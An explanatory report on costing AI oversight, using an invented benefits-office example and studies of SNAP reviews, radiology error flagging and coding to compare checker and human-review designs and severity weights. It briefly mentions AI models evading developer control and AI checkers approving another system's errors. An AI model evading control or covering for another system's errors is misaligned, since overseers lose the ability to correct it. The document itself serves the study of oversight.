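# Valuing cost per prevented severe error when setting AI oversight budgets

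## What cost per prevented severe error measures

Cost per prevented severe error measures the value for money of checking an AI system's work. An organisation that uses AI to settle insurance claims or decide who receives a state benefit can expect some outputs to be wrong and a few of those to do serious damage. To decide how many checks to pay for, it can divide their cost by the number of serious errors they stop from doing harm, then compare the result with the most it would pay to prevent one such error. Health economists have long used such ratios, including for prescribing mistakes. Published figures for AI oversight are scarcer, and some of the most detailed come from simulation.

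### What an oversight budget buys

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. They assess oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. In this report, an oversight design is an arrangement of people and software that checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can correct or stop them. The term is slightly broader than human oversight because software may do all the checking.

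Reviewers' time is the most obvious item in the budget. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, in which an experienced caseworker checks a decision before the money goes out. The simulation assumes that a reviewer needs 5 minutes to look into a discrepancy flagged by an AI tool and 10 minutes to search one part of an unflagged case, such as earned income. At $40 an hour, including wages and benefits, each flag costs about $3.33 to review and each search costs about $6.67. These figures exclude the cost of building the tool and the time caseworkers spend correcting errors.

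Software can take over part of the work, but this uses computing power and takes time. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services. In one configuration, the tool then checked its own output against the source in a second pass. A run took 22.1 seconds with the second pass and 11.9 seconds without it, and accuracy was 94.8% in both cases.

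The cost of oversight includes harmful delays, even though nobody is billed for them. Ten extra seconds rarely matter, but days in a reviewer's queue matter to someone who needs the money for food. Chohlas-Wood warns that review before payment could slow approvals and lead to burdensome requests for documents, but did not measure either effect.

Audits come even later. In SNAP, state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases every month by rereading the file and interviewing the household again. By then the household has already received the benefit, so the audit can prevent only future errors, and only if someone uses the findings to fix a rule, a form or software.

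An organisation cannot do all of this checking before launch. AI agents are systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little instruction, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every possible sequence in advance. Thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is also too expensive for most of the organisations that use them. Somebody therefore has to check the system while it runs, which makes oversight a yearly expense.

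### The benefits-office case

The benefits-office case is an invented example with round figures. A government office uses an AI system to make 1,000,000 benefit decisions a year. Of these, 500 are severe errors, or one in every 2,000.

A severe error is an AI error whose harm reaches a set level. The office must set that level before it starts counting, because otherwise it could change the level afterwards to make its preferred design look cheap. Here, a severe error means wrongly stopping a disability payment. Underpaying someone by a few dollars is also an error, but it is not counted among the 500.

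The setting is realistic enough. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported that US states are increasingly using AI in their benefit programmes, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found legal errors in at least 2% of the automated benefit decisions it examined. It also found that quality review was less rigorous for automated claims than for traditional ones. The 2% figure can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would wrongly stop a disability payment, because the department's system applies predefined rules and the figure includes legal errors of any severity.

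The office has three oversight designs to choose from:

- Design A is an automated checker, a second piece of software that reads every decision and can hold it back.
- Design B is the checker plus human review of the riskiest 5% of decisions, which makes 50,000 reviews a year.
- Design C is the checker plus human review of every decision.

C may fall well short of preventing all 500 errors. Its reviewers read an average of 2,000 decisions for each severe error among them, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. B spares reviewers most of that reading, but no person sees a severe error that falls outside the riskiest 5%. A relies on an AI checker, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns may share the failure modes of the system it checks. When that happens, the checker approves the system's errors, and the approvals falsely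 reassure the office.

### Detecting an error, correcting it and preventing its harm

A severe error counts as prevented if it would have caused harm without the oversight but does not with it. The total is net of any severe errors the oversight introduces. Preventing an error takes more than detecting it. Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring, which depends on having the right information and reading it correctly, from intervention, which depends on having the authority and the means to act. An overseer may be able to monitor a system but not intervene.

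In the SNAP simulation, reviewers correct fewer errors than the AI tool detects. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the tool flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags they check. Of every 100 visible errors, the tool flags 80 and reviewers correct 64. Errors that leave no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned, are neither flagged nor corrected. Chohlas-Wood varies both assumed percentages to see whether the results hold, but in any oversight design the share of visible errors corrected is the detection rate multiplied by the reviewers' correction rate. A supplier who quotes only the detection rate makes the tool look better at preventing errors than it is.

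Correction can also come too late. Suppose a reviewer reverses the wrongful stopping of a disability payment three weeks after the money should have arrived, and the claimant has meanwhile missed the rent. The office has corrected the error and failed to prevent its harm. (Whether a late correction should earn partial credit depends on how the office defined the harm in the first place.)

Some prevented errors would have done no harm anyway. *Digital Health Technology Interventions for Improving Medication Safety* (Insani, Zakiyah and colleagues, 2025), a review of 13 economic studies, cites earlier evidence that only about 1% of medication errors lead to harm, because many have little potential for injury and staff intercept others in time. In one programme in the review, pharmacists used software to find risky prescriptions and then worked with doctors to fix them, at a cost of about $130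 per error prevented. If the 1% held for those errors, the programme would have cost about $13,000 per harm prevented. The true figure is probably lower, since the pharmacists targeted prescriptions known to be dangerous, but the studies did not measure what share of those errors would have injured anyone.

The same reasoning applies at the benefits office. If a reviewer catches a wrongly stopped payment, but the claimant would have phoned and a clerk would have restored it before it was due, the catch does not count as a prevented severe error.

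Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracy and bias. For example, a tired reviewer can stop a payment that the AI system had rightly approved. If reviewers keep the AI system from wrongly stopping 100 disability payments but wrongly stop 10 others themselves, the oversight design has prevented a net 90 severe errors.

### The ratio and the buying rule

With those definitions in place the ratio is short:

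cost per prevented severe error = C ÷ N

C is the cost of the oversight design over some period, usually a year, and N is the number of severe errors it prevents in that period. The spending threshold, λ, is the most a decision-maker will pay to prevent one severe error. The basic rule is to buy the oversight if C ÷ N is below λ.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Financial Incentives to Promote Adherence to Depot Antipsychotic Medication*, a trial from psychiatry, sets out this rule together with an equivalent form, the net benefit:

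net benefit = (N × λ) − C

Oversight is worth buying when its net benefit is above zero. If the pharmacists prevent 1,000 errors at $130 each, a health service willing to pay $200 per error gets a net benefit of $200,000 − $130,000, or $70,000, and should buy. A service willing to pay only $100 per error would lose $30,000. The programme is the same in both cases, but the net benefit differs because the two services place different values on preventing an error.

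Both C and N are differences from some alternative. The simplest alternative is no oversight, although an office choosing among several designs also needs the extra cost of each over the next cheaper one. Sometimes the natural alternative is a better AI system. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared a cheaper model whose drafts went through an AI reviewer with a stronger model working alone. Neither arrangement let an error through in 20 test packets, but the one with the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Measured against the stronger model, the reviewer prevented no errors, so N is zero and the ratio is undefined. The net-benefit form still applies and gives a negative value, so the reviewer is not worth buying on these results. With only 20 packets, though, the test could easily have missed a kind of error that occurs once in 2,000 decisions.

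A design that prevents very few severe errors can also have a low ratio. If a check at the benefits office prevented 5 severe errors for $5,000, its ratio would be only $1,000, but 495 people would still wrongly lose their payments.

### How a price comes back in

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, describes two standard ways economists weigh costs against benefits. Cost-benefit analysis values both the costs and the benefits of each option in money, and the Green Book recommends it for detailed comparison. Cost-effectiveness analysis values only the costs in money and measures the benefit in what *A Scoping Review of Economic Evaluations* calls natural units, such as deaths prevented. The Green Book reserves this method for cases where the main benefits are hard to price or the options are different means to the same output.

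Cost per prevented severe error is a cost-effectiveness measure that divides the dollars spent on oversight by the number of wrongly stopped disability payments it prevents. Officials who would rather not put a dollar value on a disabled person's lost income can still use it to find out which of two designs prevents more of these losses for the same money.

To decide whether an oversight measure is worth buying, budget-setters need a spending threshold as well as the measure's cost per prevented severe error. That threshold is a price. *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in low- and middle-income countries* describes it as the means of converting health benefits into money so that they can be compared with costs. In the net-benefit formula, N × λ is the benefit side of a cost-benefit analysis that prices every severe error at λ.

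An organisation that declines to name a price still implies one through its choices. If it pays for one check at $8,000 per prevented error and turns down another at $12,000, it behaves as if its threshold lies between the two. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) shows the same thing with a cost formula for AI agents. The running cost of a case is the unit cost of an autonomous decision times the number of decisions, plus the extra cost of a human decision for each one the agent hands over. The paper then adds a penalty, also written λ, for every mistake the agent makes on its own. If that penalty is zero, the cheapest policy is never to hand a decision to a person.

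With cost-effectiveness analysis, the office still has to set a price for one kind of event, but it doesn't have to price everything else a design does, such as speeding up payments or catching fraud. The analysis leaves those other effects out of the count.

When the severe error is a death or an illness, decision-makers often build the threshold from one of two existing units. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the VSL is $10 million. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full quality. Neither unit directly fits a stopped disability payment, because the person first loses income.

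### Who sets the budget and who bears the harm

The organisation that uses an AI system, called the deployer, usually pays for the reviewers. The developer decides how much to spend on testing and built-in checks. Regulators can set minimum requirements for both. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems. The three may set different thresholds for the same error because each bears a different share of the harm.

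Under a 2025 US budget law, for example, states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more will have to cover at least 5% of the cost of benefits from October 2027. For some states that means hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the reviews needed to get below 6% generally cost far less than even the lowest penalty, so states have a strong financial reason to pay for them. But the error rate covers only money wrongly paid or underpaid to households in the programme. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) cites the Brookings Institution's observation that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error. Michigan has deployed an AI tool to read cases line by line before payment, but the penalty gives the state no reason to look for households it has wrongly turned away.

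The people who bear the harm may have little say. In New Zealand, CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that parliament widened automated decision-making on benefits in a single day, with no public submissions. *Modernising our processes*, from the government agency Work and Income, presents the legislation as strengthening existing safeguards. CCS Disability Action is a campaigning organisation and Work and Income is defending its own policy, so neither account establishes how safe the system is.

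The conflict is sharper at the invented benefits office than in SNAP. The office keeps the money from a wrongly stopped disability payment until the claimant wins it back, so if it counted only its own money, it would pay almost nothing to prevent the error. The Green Book tells UK public bodies to consider effects on households, businesses and the rest of society as well as on their own organisation. The benefits office does this by including the claimant's loss in its spending threshold.

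## Deciding which errors are severe and how much weight they get

The benefits office counts 500 severe errors a year, all of them wrongly stopped disability payments. If it also counted every payment that arrived a week late, it might find thousands, and its cost per prevented severe error would fall even though the checks hadn't changed. The cost per prevented severe error therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which errors the organisation counts as severe.

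### How severity classes are built

Many severity scales classify an error by what it does to one person. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) publishes a scale for medication errors that runs from category A to category I. Category A covers situations where nothing has gone wrong yet but something could. A category B error does not reach the patient, a C error reaches the patient without causing harm, and a D error requires monitoring, or treatment to prevent harm. The remaining categories cover errors that cause harm. E is temporary harm that requires treatment, F is temporary harm that also requires a hospital stay, G is permanent harm, H is harm that requires staff to intervene to keep the patient alive, and I is death.

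The order of the letters does not always match how much the patient loses. An error goes in H if staff had to resuscitate the patient, even if the patient then recovers fully, but an error that causes permanent damage can go in G, one step lower. The scale also has no weights for comparing categories, so a hospital has to decide for itself how many F errors are as bad as one G error.

A scale based on outcomes also undervalues oversight, because it grades every medication error caught in time as harmless. The same wrong dose falls in category B if a pharmacist catches it and in category I if nobody does and the patient dies. To value catching an error, the hospital has to grade it by the harm it would probably have done.

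Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded AI medical advice by its potential for harm. They built a benchmark from real consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in those cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action, including the harm that could follow from getting it wrong. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe, and if they disagreed, it went into a lower class. Under this rule, individual AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

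If only two of the three physicians had needed to agree that an error was severe, the same advice would have yielded a higher count. Requiring unanimity stops one unusually worried physician from inflating the count, but it also excludes errors that most of the panel considered severe. An organisation that pays for oversight per severe error should decide in advance what counts as severe and how many reviewers must agree.

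Over 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. A list of severe errors that covers only an AI system's harmful actions would leave out these omissions.

Legislators concerned with disasters have counted people and money instead. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most computationally demanding AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes:

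- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text with California's definition of catastrophic risk. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.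 A monetary threshold also needs rules about which losses count, and section 1423 of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, excludes falls in the value of shares from property damage.

While legislators were drafting California's bill, its threshold fell from more than 100 people in one Assembly analysis to more than 50 in a later one. The findings at the start of the final law include no reason for choosing 50. Dividing the law's $1 billion threshold by 50 does not produce a valid value of $20 million per person, because the definition counts deaths and serious injuries together. The thresholds also determine which risks developers must plan for, not how much they should spend per victim.

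These definitions would be of little use to the benefits office. An AI system that wrongly stopped every disability payment it handled would probably fall outside them, because stopping payments is not among the kinds of conduct they list.

### What a single severe class hides

An organisation that uses a single "severe" class gives every error in it the same weight and every other error no weight. California's definition puts an incident that seriously injures 51 people in the same class as one that kills 5 million. At the benefits office, a claimant who goes without money for a month counts the same as one who goes without it for a year.

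Errors just below the severity threshold can matter too. Suppose two oversight designs, X and Y, each cost $400,000. X prevents 100 moderate errors and 5 severe ones, while Y prevents 20 moderate errors and 8 severe ones. Y has the better ratio, at $50,000 per prevented severe error compared with $80,000 for X. But the ratio doesn't count the 80 additional moderate errors that X prevents.

To include those errors, the organisation needs a severity weight, which is the number of errors of a reference class that one error of another class counts as. Here the reference class is a moderate error, and w is the number of moderate errors that one severe error is worth. The weighted totals are:

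X = 100 + 5w

Y = 20 + 8w

Y comes out ahead when 3w is greater than 80, so one severe error has to count for more than about 27 moderate ones.

| One severe error counts as | X | Y | Better design |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 moderate error | 105 | 28 | X |
| 3 moderate errors | 115 | 44 | X |
| 20 moderate errors | 200 | 180 | X |
| 27 moderate errors | 235 | 236 | Y, barely |
| 50 moderate errors | 350 | 420 | Y |

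Published weights can be a poor guide to what w should be. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24, so a severe error counted as much as three moderate ones. With that weight, X wins easily. But they chose the weights by searching for values at which the ranking of AI systems stayed stable when the weights changed a little, then took the lowest values that met their standard. That is a sensible way to build a leaderboard, but the weights weren't made for choosing between X and Y, and they provide no evidence that a severe error does three times as much harm to a patient as a moderate one.

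It is often easier to work out the break-even weight before debating the true weight. Managers who disagree over whether a severe error is as bad as 50 moderate ones or 500 can still agree to buy Y, because both weights are above the break-even weight of 27. They need a more exact weight only if some of them think it is below 27.

For simplicity, the benefits office gives each of its 500 severe errors the same weight and reports lesser errors separately. Equal weights would mislead the office if one design mostly prevented month-long gaps in payment and another mostly prevented year-long ones.

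### Weight in proportion to loss

The simplest way to set a weight is to measure what people lose. If a moderate error costs a claimant $300 and a severe one costs $6,000, the severe error counts as 20 moderate ones and X is better. If the severe error costs $9,000, it counts as 30 and Y is better. The same method works with quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) when the loss is to health. One advantage of this method is that an organisation can check its weights by following up people who suffered each kind of error.

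The difficulty is choosing the right loss to measure. A missing $300 may mean a missed rent payment for one household and a smaller bank balance for another. If the office counts only the dollars, it treats the two losses as equal. It can deal with this by measuring the consequences, such as evictions and debt, but those take longer to appear and cost more to trace. (Whether the harm can be undone is a separate ground for giving it weight.)

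Organisations often measure an error's severity in money because the figures are already in their records. In medical coding, hospitals assign diagnosis codes to each admission, and under many payment systems those codes help determine what the hospital receives. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) used a simulation to test AI systems that read discharge summaries and assign the codes. It weighted each error by the average payment level of the admissions in which that code appears, and again by the payment level of the admission itself. A code the system wrongly added counted half as much as one it missed.

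They then simulated a human reviewer correcting every error in 20% of admissions. When they chose the admissions with the highest estimated revenue-weighted error, revenue-weighted error fell by 43.2%. When they chose the admissions in which the AI system was least confident, it fell by 19.7%, about the same as the 20.0% from choosing at random. A perfect ranking of the admissions would have reduced it by 47.4%.

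The system's confidence was almost useless for finding the errors that mattered most when weighted by revenue. The comparison favours targeting by revenue, though, because Chen and colleagues used the same kind of revenue weighting to choose the admissions and to score the result. Part of the gain probably came from picking out admissions with many errors as well as expensive ones, since targeting by revenue also improved ordinary coding accuracy more than targeting by confidence did.

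The simulation also assumed perfect reviewers. When Chen and colleagues let reviewers miss 30% of the errors in front of them, the reduction fell from 43.2% to 30.2%. They did not model reviewers who introduce new errors, which would lower the reduction further.

Lost revenue does not measure harm to patients, because a wrong code can cost a hospital a great deal without affecting the patient, while an error that misleads the next doctor may cost the hospital nothing. The weights in this study did not reliably measure even lost revenue. Chen and colleagues took 20 codes with high weights or high total exposure, removed them one at a time from admissions, and reran the official payment software. Under the US system, only 6 of the 20 codes ever changed the payment group when removed. The code for pneumonia caught from a ventilator had one of the larger weights, yet removing it changed nothing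 in any of 114 admissions. The weight showed that the code tends to appear in expensive admissions, but an error in such a code is not necessarily expensive.

A hospital that wanted to protect patients could keep the study's method but change the weights, ranking admissions by the expected harm of an error. It would first have to estimate that harm, because no billing system records it.

### Extra weight for the worst off

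Proportional weighting treats equal losses equally, whoever suffers them. Some people think a loss should count for more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, applies a version of this idea. It lets the NHS pay more than the standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for medicines that treat the most severe diseases.

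NICE's methods manual has set out the multipliers since 2022. NICE estimates how many QALYs patients can expect to lose to their condition under current care, compared with people of the same age and sex who don't have it. If the loss is at least 12 QALYs, or 85% of what they would otherwise have had, each QALY that a new treatment gains counts as 1.2. The weight rises to 1.7 if the loss is at least 18 QALYs, or 95%. All other gains count as 1.

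The multiplier depends on how ill patients are before they get the new treatment, not on how much the treatment helps them. An organisation that multiplied all its severe errors by 1.7 would be using the number without following the rule behind it. A benefits office would follow the rule more closely by giving extra weight to errors, moderate or severe, that affect claimants with no savings or other income.

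Suppose, though, that the severe errors in the X and Y example fall mainly on people who are already very badly off, and the moderate ones don't. With NICE's largest multiplier, a severe error that causes 10 times the loss of a moderate one would count as much as 17 moderate ones, and X would still be better. At 20 times the loss, it would count as much as 34, and Y would be better. The extra weight changes the choice only if the ratio of losses is between about 16 and 27.

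Giving priority to the worst off has wide appeal, but that principle does not determine how large the multiplier should be. NICE set its multipliers so that the new system would cost about as much overall as the rule it replaced, which gave extra weight to treatments at the end of life. That constraint is reasonable for a health service with a fixed budget, but it gives an AI deployer no reason to choose a multiplier of 1.7 over 1.3 or 3.

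### Whether a child's life should count double

A recent dispute in the United States shows that an agency's multiplier for a group of people may not last if the evidence for it is thin. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued guidance that set the value of a statistical life (VSL) for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. On 24 February 2026 the CPSC withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) and went back to a single value for all ages.

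The CPSC had serious reasons for doubling the value for children. In the surveys it relied on, people were generally willing to pay more to reduce a risk of death to a child than to an adult. A child who dies also usually loses more years of life. The 2024 guidance acknowledged that other agencies used one value for everyone and that this was simpler, but the CPSC argued that as an independent agency it didn't have to follow their guidelines. It also used the doubled value only in sensitivity analysis, where analysts change an assumption to see whether the answer changes.

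In explaining the reversal, the CPSC objected that the doubling rested on four surveys, two of them from outside the United States, and that some of the differences they found between children and adults were not statistically significant. The surveys asked about deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, not from dangerous products. Lisa Robinson, a co-author of the research review behind the guidance, had told the CPSC that the evidence was too uncertain to support such a multiplier in the agency's main results.

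Robinson also thought it unrealistic that the value of protecting someone would halve on their eighteenth birthday. The CPSC adopted this criticism and added that a single multiplier ignores the differences between infants and teenagers. It also complained that the guidance never defined when childhood ends, although its own notice describes the rule as applying to people under 18.

The CPSC's other reasons concerned its own position more than the value of children's lives. It wanted to match other federal agencies, feared that courts would strike down rules based on an unusual method, and worried about appearing to inflate benefits to justify rules it already favoured. It noted that it could still openly choose, as a matter of policy, to prioritise dangers to children.

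A fixed cutoff at 18 is hard to defend, and the evidence for a multiplier of 2 was weak, but that weakness is not strong evidence for a multiplier of 1. An organisation whose AI system makes decisions about children can calculate its results with and without the extra weight. If the same oversight design is better in both cases, the organisation doesn't need to settle the question. If the weight changes which design is better, the people approving the budget should know that.

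### Many victims in one incident

Some organisations would pay more to prevent one accident that kills 100 people than to prevent 100 accidents that each kill one. Economists call this scale aversion, or catastrophe aversion. It matters for AI because one faulty update can cause the same mistake in thousands of cases in a single day.

Suppose an agency could split its claims between two unrelated AI systems, each with the same chance of a serious fault. The expected number of victims would not change, but a single fault could reach only half the claimants. The split has no value if the agency weights errors in proportion to loss, but an agency that gives extra weight to faults harming many people at once has a reason to pay for the second system.

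Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that scale aversion can conflict with fairness. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, it seems fairer to give each of them an independent 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is still one, but now there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. Avoiding any chance of two deaths therefore means choosing the less fair of the two arrangements.

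Keeney's result holds when the risks are independent. But if a coin toss decides which of two people will die, their risks are equal and there is never more than one death. An organisation can therefore sometimes achieve both fairness and protection from disaster, but only if it can control how the risks are linked. An AI deployer often can't, because it doesn't know which claimants share the feature that will cause the system to make errors.

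The public may not consider each death worse when many people die at once. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people to compare preventing deaths on the London Underground with preventing deaths on the roads. They found little support for paying more per life on the grounds that many people would die in one accident. People did value Underground safety about 50% more highly, but for reasons such as passengers' lack of control. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed later research and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

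Large incidents can still deserve more weight per victim if each victim loses more. If 10,000 people lose their payments on the same morning, the phone lines jam, food banks run out, and everyone waits longer for help. Proportional weighting already counts this extra loss. Scale can also reduce the loss per victim, since staff are likely to notice 10,000 stopped payments within hours, while the same number of scattered errors might go unnoticed for months. An organisation should estimate these effects before it adds extra weight for scale, or it may count the same harm twice. Extreme losses of unknown probability raise a separate problem.

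### Whether enough minor harms can outweigh a grave one

All the weights so far are finite, so enough moderate errors will always outweigh a severe one. Some philosophers reject this. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines Jones, a worker trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue him at once, however many millions are watching. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and Scanlon does not think the viewers' complaints can be added together to outweigh his.

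Scanlon leaves room for adding up harms that are closer in severity. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes that a lesser harm is close enough if a person facing it could permissibly spare herself from it instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. She may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But she might be allowed to save her own legs instead of the stranger's life, so enough people losing their legs could outweigh a death.

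If the moderate errors in the example fail Voorhoeve's test, Y is the better design, even if X prevented a million of them. If they pass, the organisation still has to choose a weight. At the benefits office, a payment that arrives a day late would probably fail when compared with a disability payment wrongly stopped for months, while a missed month's rent would probably pass. Somewhere between the two, a slightly worse delay would make a harm that had counted for nothing begin to count, and it is hard to see why the change should be so abrupt.

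Alastair Norcross argues against Scanlon's view itself in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people do not think a government must impose one regardless of the inconvenience. They accept that many small gains in convenience can outweigh some deaths. He also argues that one death is less bad than some large number of slightly lesser injuries, each of those injuries is less bad than some number of slightly lesser ones, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some number of headaches must be worse than a death. To avoid that conclusion, a defender of Scanlon must show that a step fails or deny that the comparisons carry over.

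Defenders can answer that drivers are not in Jones's position. Each driver gains from faster travel and bears a small share of the risk, and nobody knows in advance who will die. Jones is already suffering, and he gets nothing from the broadcast. An oversight budget looks more like the speed limit, because the organisation sets it before anyone knows whose case will go wrong. The organisation also has to weigh short delays for many people against grave harm to a few, since reviewing every decision delays every claimant. If a wrongly stopped payment outweighed any number of short delays, the benefits office would have to keep adding checks as long as one more might prevent a severe error.

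The comparison with drivers is weaker when some people bear the risk and others gain from it. Only people who claim disability payments can have them wrongly stopped, while the savings from a smaller oversight budget go to taxpayers, most of whom will never claim these payments.

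## Estimating the severe errors prevented and the full cost

Once the benefits office has decided what counts as a severe error, it can estimate how many each oversight design would prevent and what the design would cost. To estimate the errors prevented, the office has to combine several rates, and small samples give poor estimates of some of them. The cost is easier to find, but a budget that lists only salaries and software leaves out a good part of it.

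### The counting chain

In the SNAP simulation, the share of visible errors corrected was the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate. A full count of prevented severe errors extends that multiplication:

severe errors prevented = outputs × severe error rate × share examined × share detected × share corrected in time − severe errors introduced

The "share examined" is the share of severe errors examined, not the share of outputs. A design that examines 5% of outputs may examine far more than 5% of severe errors if it selects the outputs most likely to contain them.

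At the benefits office, the first two terms give 500 severe errors a year. The automated checker prevents a net 200 of them. That leaves 300 for human reviewers to find, either in the riskiest 5% of decisions (design B) or in all decisions (design C).

| Human review after the checker | Riskiest 5% | Every decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions reviewed | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Severe errors among them | 200 | 300 |
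| Share detected and corrected in time | 80% | 80% |
| Severe errors corrected | 160 | 240 |
| Severe errors introduced | 10 | 40 |
| Net severe errors prevented | 150 | 200 |

Adding the checker's 200 gives 200 for design A, 350 for B and 400 for C.

B depends heavily on choosing the right decisions to review. A random 5% would contain only 15 of the 300 remaining errors. Reviewers would correct 12 of them and, at the rate assumed for full review, introduce 2, for a net reduction of 10 errors instead of 150. The example assumes that reviewers reading everything still correct 80% of the errors, which favors C because the reviewers would probably tire.

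Some flags lead to no correction. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of the runs, something flagged that the work had gone off course, but no response removed the error. The sample leaves out any run that succeeded because a flag led to a correction, so this finding doesn't mean that the correction rate for AI agents is zero.

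### What belongs in the cost

The full cost of an oversight design includes:

- wages, including training, supervision and the time staff spend putting errors right
- software, including computing power and maintenance
- delay, meaning what people lose while their decisions wait for a check
- false alarms, which take up time even though the output was sound
- useful outputs that the oversight blocks

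The benefits office pays $200,000 a year for the checker and $10 for each human review, and these figures include every cost on the list. If each review took ten minutes at the wage Chohlas-Wood used, wages would come to $6.67, leaving $3.33 for the other costs. If each review also delayed a payment by a day, and the office valued a day's wait at $1, the delay would account for almost a third of that $3.33.

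B's 50,000 reviews therefore cost $500,000 on top of the checker. Dividing that by the 150 extra severe errors they prevent gives an incremental cost of about $3,300. (Incremental cost is the extra cost of a design over the next cheaper one, divided by the extra severe errors it prevents.)

False alarms can cost a lot even when the checker is rarely wrong, because nearly all the decisions it reviews are sound. If it wrongly held back 1% of the sound decisions, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a year. Resolving them at $10 each would use half of its $200,000 budget.

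The office must not count the same harm twice. A day's delay belongs in the cost. But if a false alarm delays a disability payment long enough to meet the definition of a severe error, the office should count that delay among the errors introduced and leave it out of the cost. The office can also subtract savings from the cost, such as those from appeals it no longer has to hear, provided it hasn't already included them in its spending threshold.

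### A radiology study that charged for every flag

Published accounts of AI checking seldom include the cost of false alarms, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) included it in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*. They took 1,000 real radiology reports from a hospital database, 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, and used language models to look for errors that a reader could spot without seeing the images. One report, for example, noted fluid around both lungs in its findings but no such fluid in its conclusion.

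The simplest version gave a model the whole report and asked it to find errors and rule out false alarms in one pass. The two-pass version first used a cheaper model to cut the report down to its findings and conclusions. The three-pass version added a final pass, in which a model rechecked each suspected error and dropped those that looked like false alarms. Physicians and radiologists then judged every report still flagged. Kim and colleagues assumed a fee of $3 for each flagged report, whether or not the flag was correct, and added the cost of running the models.

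| Version | True flags | False flags | Model cost | Total cost | Cost per true error found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One pass | 12 | 179 | $9.72 | $585.66 | $49 |
| Two passes | 13 | 151 | $6.85 | $498.79 | $38 |
| Three passes | 14 | 74 | $5.58 | $269.52 | $19 |

(The one-pass total charges for 192 flagged reports, one more than the true and false flags add up to.)

Running the models made up at most about 2% of the total cost. Nearly all the rest paid for people to review reports that had no errors. If Kim and colleagues had counted only the cost of true flags, all three versions would have cost between $3.40 and $3.81 per error, and there would have been little reason to prefer one over another. When the cost of false flags is included, the three-pass version costs less than half as much per error as the one-pass version.

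The $19 is only a cost per error found, because the study used old reports and could not prevent any harm. If one in four of the errors would have seriously harmed a patient, and staff had corrected all of those in time, the three-pass version would have cost about $77 per severe error prevented.

The radiologists read only flagged reports, so we can't tell from the study how many errors all three versions missed. The evidence that the cheapest version also found the most errors is weak, because counts of 12, 13 and 14 are too close to tell apart in a sample of this size. The evidence that false flags fell, from 179 to 74, is much stronger.

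### Why the number prevented is hard to measure

An office can calculate the cost of its reviews from its payroll, but it has no record of the harm they prevented. The closest record is the reviewers' log of corrections, which can lead the office to overestimate or underestimate that harm.

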